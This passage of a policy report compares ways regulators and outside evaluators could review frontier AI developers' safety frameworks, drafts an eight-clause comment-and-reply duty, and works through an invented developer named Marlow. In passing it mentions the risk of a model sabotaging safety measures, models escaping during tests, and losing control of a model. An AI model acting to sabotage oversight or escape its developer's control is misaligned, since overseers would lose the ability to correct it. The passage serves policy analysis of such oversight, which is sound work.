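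Anthropic also invited METR to review its pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work or safety measures, and published the report and the review together in October 2025. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Publishing the review lets readers see a disagreement that the company might otherwise have settled privately, but it doesn't oblige the company to say what it will change.

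Government testers without binding powers have had some success with narrower findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Such findings are easy for a company to accept because a security flaw is embarrassing, the tester can show that it exists, and fixing it usually takes little work. It would be harder to persuade a company that its threshold for stopping development is too high.

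These reviews all depend on the developer's invitation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although a few days later the company committed to embedding outside evaluators in its work. No rule allowed AISI to insist on access. In any industry, an evaluator who depends on the company for access may also hesitate to publish harsh criticism. Nobody has to check later whether a company kept the promises it made in its answers, and after an open-weight release like gpt-oss, there may be little the company can still correct.

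### The five steps compared

The table applies the five steps of a regulator comment to each channel, as of early December 2026.

| Step | EU AI Office | US pre-release review | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets information | Yes: frameworks, model reports, incident reports and formal requests | Yes, if the developer grants access; cyber capabilities only | Only what the developer shares |
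| Comments | Yes, in private dialogues | Possibly; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | Yes, and publishes some of them |
| Receives a reply | Companies have answered its questions; no known duty to give reasons for refusing a suggestion | No duty to reply | Only if the developer chooses; OpenAI did for gpt-oss |
| Checks what the developer did | Has the power to evaluate models, but has announced no evaluation | No published procedure | No right to check |
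| Escalates or closes | Can request measures, make commitments binding and impose fines; so far has only requested information | No sanction in the order, but the government used export controls against Anthropic | Can only publish its criticism |

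## Proposals for review and response duties on frontier AI developers

OpenAI answered its gpt-oss reviewers voluntarily, and in June 2026 it proposed that Congress require something similar of the leading American developers. Of the main proposals that companies, campaigners and lawmakers made that year, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to a duty to reply to a regulator's non-binding comments. However, the comments would concern a particular model and its safeguards rather than the developer's safety framework.

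The table runs from the reviewer with the least power over a developer that disagrees to the reviewer with the most.

| Proposal | Reviewer | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal testing centre | It may release the model, but must publish the findings and its response |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body with government backing | At first it may release the model; later the model must pass |
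| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | It may carry on unless a federal judge halts the model |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Government examiners | Development or deployment stops until they settle the dispute |
| California's expert recommendations | Licensed auditors and state officials | The state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| UK Commons committee report | A new regulator | The regulator can pause training or prohibit release |

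None of these had become law by early December 2026.

### Review that leaves the decision to the developer

OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to make them. Federal agencies would stop using models that had not been through a recognised evaluation. A company that avoided the review would therefore lose government business, but apparently a company that took part and rejected every recommendation would not.

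OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. It also worries that slow reviews would discourage companies from releasing models in stages and learning from each release, so it asks for a legal time limit on reviews. If CAISI missed the limit because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a think-tank critique with the same title as the blueprint, argues that "mandatory" here means something close to advisory. The time limit makes this worse, because the review would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan would prefer a missed deadline to trigger a short extension. She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put one government censor between a company and its release, and thinks that publicity plus liability would be workable for most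 risks. She objects because neither a published disagreement nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. This seems right. OpenAI also gives nobody the specific job of checking whether a developer carried out a change it had accepted.

OpenAI later asked for more, calling for mandatory national rules, including rules on when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative*. In its own statement, OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, a promise that leaves the judgement with the company.

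In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight. TechCentral reports that developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The plan would thus move from a review that companies can ignore to one they must pass, apparently with no stage in between at which they would have to explain a refusal.

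The plan's main attraction is predictability. When the government cut off Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic complained that there had been no rules or protocol. Hassabis's body would test against a published protocol. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all spoke well of the idea within a day or so. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", and that comparable international bodies had worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The government would also keep its export-control powers, so officials could still act outside the protocol.

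Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in its work. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included independent evaluators in his principles for AI legislation in a November essay. Evaluators who work inside a company can object while its staff are still choosing a threshold, months before a launch, but the company can proceed despite their objections unless a law prevents it.

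### Review backed by a power to stop

Amodei argued in June for a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has since drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' note *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. Only the department could then act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

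The judge could do so only if the model was likely to cause harm soon on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so a developer would have much better protection against a sudden shutdown than Anthropic had in June. But if an evaluator thought that a developer's threshold for biological risk was twice as high as it should be, and no dangerous model existed yet, nothing in this account would make the developer answer, though the evaluator could presumably put the criticism in writing.

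Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the reviewer far more power. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, and private auditors could never make the second judgement. If the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. Senior officials could also issue emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

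*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* justifies ARI's proposal by claiming that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause fits that description. The proposal's weak point is the halt during disputes, because the blueprint sets no deadline for resolving them. An examiner could win any argument by prolonging it, much as the officials who certify car engines can.

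On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a four-person expert panel. Random Lengths News reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, officials could also order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers would have to show that they could switch a model off, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. Newsom argues that Washington has left companies to police themselves. A shutdown power deals with emergencies, but most disagreements about a framework happen long before an emergency.

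The same day, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain's AISI tests models by invitation, and the MPs point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. They want a separate regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers, answerable to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

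Jurisdiction is the difficulty for Britain because, as the committee accepts, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop a service in Britain but could hardly pause a training run in Texas. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he wanted transparency from developers, independent experts to assess them, and an international agreement in 2027.

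The MPs are like a regulator that can only comment, because ministers need not adopt a parliamentary committee's recommendations but are supposed to answer them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called in September for new AI legislation, gives the government two months to respond.

### A comment-and-reply duty, clause by clause

OpenAI's blueprint includes a comment and a public reply but little follow-up, while ARI's includes strong powers but describes no written exchange over the disputed point. The draft below is this report's own illustration of how a legislature could combine the two, with most of its parts taken from regulators discussed earlier.

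1. The duty covers the companies that California's SB 53 already treats as large frontier developers.
2. A developer files its framework with the regulator every year, and files any material change 30 days before the change takes effect.
3. At least 60 days before releasing a model, the developer files its test results, the thresholds it applied, its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It files the same documents when staff outside the testing team start using the model. The regulator sees everything unredacted.
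4. The regulator has 30 days to comment on each filing. A comment identifies the passage or figure at issue, gives the evidence, states what would settle the matter, and carries a grade of urgent or ordinary. Only a risk of mass casualties or of losing control of a model counts as urgent. If the regulator needs more time it gets one extension of 14 days, after which the developer may release the model.
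5. The developer answers an urgent comment within 10 days and an ordinary one within 60. It can accept and give a completion date, propose an alternative, or refuse and give reasons. A named executive signs the answer. The developer may not release the model until it has answered every urgent comment.
6. If the developer refuses an urgent comment, the regulator has five days to withdraw, revise or reaffirm it. The developer then has five days to give a final answer.
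7. When the developer releases the model, the regulator publishes the comments and answers, with redactions. It lists each accepted action as open until it has evidence that the developer has finished.
8. If the final answer to an urgent comment is a refusal, or the developer misses a promised date, the head of the regulator has 10 days to choose. The head either orders a hold of up to 21 days or publishes signed reasons for not ordering one. The developer can challenge a hold in court at once, and only a court can extend it.

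Under this draft, a developer can lawfully reject any comment, but it breaks the law if it doesn't reply, releases a model too early or ignores a hold. The draft allows holds because a firm that expects no consequence will put little effort into a comment it dislikes.

Two of the clauses put pressure on the regulator. The nuclear weapons board was slow to answer a partial refusal, so clause 6 gives the regulator five days to answer one. Under clause 8, an official would have had to sign an explanation for the supervisors' delay over Silicon Valley Bank. A timid official could still sign an explanation every time, but the public would at least know who had decided not to act and why.

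The narrow definition of "urgent" protects developers. If every comment could lead to a hold, developers would accept bad comments along with good ones, as banks tend to do with their examiners' comments. But the narrow definition also gives the regulator less leverage over matters such as fraud or privacy, which it could raise only as ordinary comments.

### An invented example

Marlow, an imaginary developer, plans to release a model on 1 June. Its framework requires stricter biological safeguards once a model enables 60 per cent of novices to complete a set laboratory task. In Marlow's trial, 18 of 40 novices (45 per cent) succeeded, so it plans to use ordinary safeguards.

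| Date | Days before release | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 60 | Marlow files its results |
| 2 May | 30 | The regulator sends an urgent comment |
| 12 May | 20 | Marlow refuses |
| 17 May | 15 | The regulator drops one request and revises the other |
| 22 May | 10 | Marlow gives its final answer |
| 1 June | 0 | The head of the regulator must have decided on a hold |

In its comment, the regulator objects that Marlow has never explained why it set the threshold at 60 per cent, and thinks 40 per cent would be safer. It also objects that the trial had only 40 people, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The true figure could be between 30 and 60 per cent, so the model might already be at the threshold. The regulator asks Marlow either to lower the threshold or to repeat the trial with 160 people, which would halve the margin of error.

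Marlow refuses both. It replies that the regulator read the framework in January and raised no objection to the threshold, that finishing the task is a long way from making a weapon, and that a larger trial would take ten weeks, by which time a rival will have released a similar model.

The regulator concedes that it should have raised the threshold in January, and moves that question to the next annual review. It stands by its point about the trial, since a rival's plans don't affect what Marlow's model can do. But it now proposes that Marlow release the model on time and keep the stricter safeguards on until the larger trial is finished. In its final answer, Marlow says those safeguards would block too many legitimate questions from university biologists. It offers to run the trial after release and report by 17 August.

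The head of the regulator should base the decision on how Marlow plans to release the model. If customers will use it through Marlow's own servers, the company can switch on the stricter safeguards within hours of a bad result, so the head could reasonably sign an explanation, let the release go ahead and list the trial as open until 17 August. If Marlow misses that date, clause 8 applies again.

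If Marlow plans to publish the weights, the head should order a hold, because nobody can add a safeguard after publication. But the hold lasts 21 days and the trial takes 70, so the regulator would have to persuade a court to extend the hold. A better draft would require developers to file 120 days before publishing weights. The regulator's comment would then arrive 90 days before release and Marlow's final answer 70 days before, leaving just enough time for the trial.

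The exchange was better than a flat refusal, even though Marlow never accepted the original comment. The regulator gave up a demand it had made too late, Marlow agreed to a trial it had first rejected, and anyone can check in August whether Marlow kept its promise. A real company might give vaguer answers.

### Release races

A developer in a race will resent 60 days of review, twice the maximum in Hassabis's plan. The delay would be shorter if the company filed while it was still testing, but it might then have to file again if later training changed the results. Companies sometimes accept delays of about this length. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was putting off the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. However, this was only one company, and it chose both to delay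 and when to do so.

Placing the duty on every large developer removes part of the problem, because rivals face the same wait, but it does less about competitors abroad. Hassabis would apply his standards to every frontier model, wherever it was developed, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. A legislature could refuse market access to developers that don't take part, which would matter to a company selling a service but hardly at all to one giving its model weights away.

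If every small update had to wait 60 days, developers would release fewer fixes, including safety fixes. OpenAI addresses this by setting thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Regulators using such thresholds would have to measure the change from the last version they reviewed. Otherwise, a company could split a large change into small updates and never have to file.

### Published weights and internal use

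Publishing weights also defeats the tracking in clause 7. Khan points out that a developer can't observe incidents once other people are running its model, so a duty to report them has little effect. The regulator's comments would therefore need to have nearly all their effect before release, and there is a good case for an automatic hold whenever a developer refuses an urgent comment about a model whose weights it intends to publish. Companies that favour open release would object that this treats them worse than companies that sell access. It does treat them worse, because companies that sell access can still correct a mistake after release.

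Internal use of a model creates risk before a release date is set. The break-ins of summer 2026 came from models that were being tested. OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation by CAISI only before public release and incident reports only for deployed models, but it also calls for periodic outside assessments that would cover internal use. ARI counts internal use as deployment, so all its standards would apply to it.

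Clause 3 is a compromise that requires a filing when wider internal use begins but does not make staff wait for comments. Developers may find this tolerable because some already stop to check at that point. OpenAI says it introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before broader internal deployment, and it could send the regulator the result. But a model can do harm during the 30 days in which the regulator is reading, and some models will escape during tests before any filing. A comment system handles both problems badly, and rules on how securely a company must isolate its tests would do better. Khan's worry about undefined measurements also applies less to such rules, since an inspector can check whether a test computer can reach the internet.

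### Few reviewers

A rough calculation suggests that the regulator would need about 40 review staff. Khan counts about five frontier developers. If each files six models a year and each review occupies eight people for 30 days, there would be 30 reviews a year, or about two and a half at any one time, which would need 20 people. Releases tend to cluster, so 40 is a safer figure. At $400,000 per person, the staff would cost $16 million a year.

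CAISI, the American testing centre, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. CAISI therefore could not afford this work on top of its existing duties, though AISI probably could. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but thinks the harder problem is finding experts, because industry pays so much more. Most people who know how to evaluate these models have worked at the companies that build them and may want to go back, so Khan recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

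Private auditors could add capacity, but they have their own reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The California panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and ARI would pass all auditors' fees through a fund that the regulator controls. Khan doubts that a private auditing industry is needed at all, since there are only five developers to cover. Government staff could do the first reviews sooner, because a law that depended on certified auditors would have to wait for them to exist.

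Comments have an advantage over approvals. A regulator with 40 staff can comment on just the three worst problems in a filing, whereas one that has to certify a model as safe must look at everything.

### Confidential information

Developers have good reasons for secrecy. A malicious user might learn from a full account of the Marlow trial which model to try, and competitors would learn even from the existence of a comment that a release was about two months away or less. Clause 7 therefore delays publication until release, but then outsiders who might have supported the regulator learn of the dispute only when it is over.

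Companies can also abuse redaction. Khan notes that categories such as trade secrets and security are broad enough to cover almost anything, and that an annual audit of whether a company follows its own framework would not catch excessive redactions. She suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone adjudicate disputes over what the public may see. The adjudicator could apply the fairly simple rule that a reply must always show the decision, the date and the general reason. The energy department already publishes this information about nuclear weapons sites.

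ARI would keep one subject mostly confidential: how far AI systems are doing their own research and development. Developers would file quarterly figures, such as the share of computing power devoted to work without human direction, and would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Confidentiality might lead companies to report more honestly, but a regulator concerned about the figures would have to rely on its own powers, because few outsiders could press the concern.

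### The case for binding standards now

Supporters of binding rules can accept everything above and still think the comment stage wastes time. Developers have changed their promises when it suited them, and the possible harm is too large for trial and error. Davis-Besse, Fukushima and Silicon Valley Bank all involved firms that cooperated with their regulators' requests but acted late. A 21-day hold is a small threat to a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model. ARI concludes that companies can advise on the standards but government must write and enforce them.

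Part of the reply is that it is unclear what the rule should say. For Marlow, a legislator would have to decide whether the threshold should be 40 or 60 per cent, on which laboratory task, and with how many participants. The Commons committee lists the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. To address this, ARI proposes that developers file their frameworks first and that the regulator then raise the minimum standards at regular intervals, drawing on what developers have published, government testing and independent research. But that process also starts with officials reading and judging frameworks. Officials would have better evidence for the first set of standards if they had to put their criticisms in writing and the companies had to answer.

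This reply is weaker where the right rule is already fairly clear. Companies should isolate dangerous tests, protect their weights, report break-ins and be able to shut a model down. Asking a company to explain why it would prefer not to do these things seems pointless.

### The case that fixed rules would be premature

Much of the argument for waiting comes from Khan's critique. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and several of OpenAI's proposed duties depend on the term "severe risk", which is undefined. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. An American agency must also consult and give reasons before changing a binding rule, so a rule written in 2027 around the Marlow test might still be in force after developers had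 found a much better test.

Rules can also favour the companies they constrain. A company with billions in revenue can absorb expensive testing more easily, as TechRadar's article points out, and Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The proposals try to limit this by covering only the largest developers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, for example, would cover only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or an AI research budget above $1 billion.

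The main objection to waiting is that it leaves each company's own threshold in force, and that threshold may be just as wrong as a regulator's would have been. Uncertainty also has no set end date, so waiting can be justified for years. A legislature could address this by adding a ninth clause that applies when the regulator reaffirms essentially the same comment to three developers within two years. The regulator would then have to either propose a binding rule on the point or publish its reasons for not doing so. The regulator might avoid repeating a comment to escape this duty, so an outside body would need to review the record periodically.

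Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to existing state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks, and Anthropic's bill would override some of them. Khan warns that this could displace working laws years before the federal replacement is ready. ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only if the federal requirement covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. The comment duty drafted here would fail that test if it replaced SB 53. California can already penalise a company for breaking its own framework, while clauses 1 to 8 would mostly require the company to explain the breach to the regulator.
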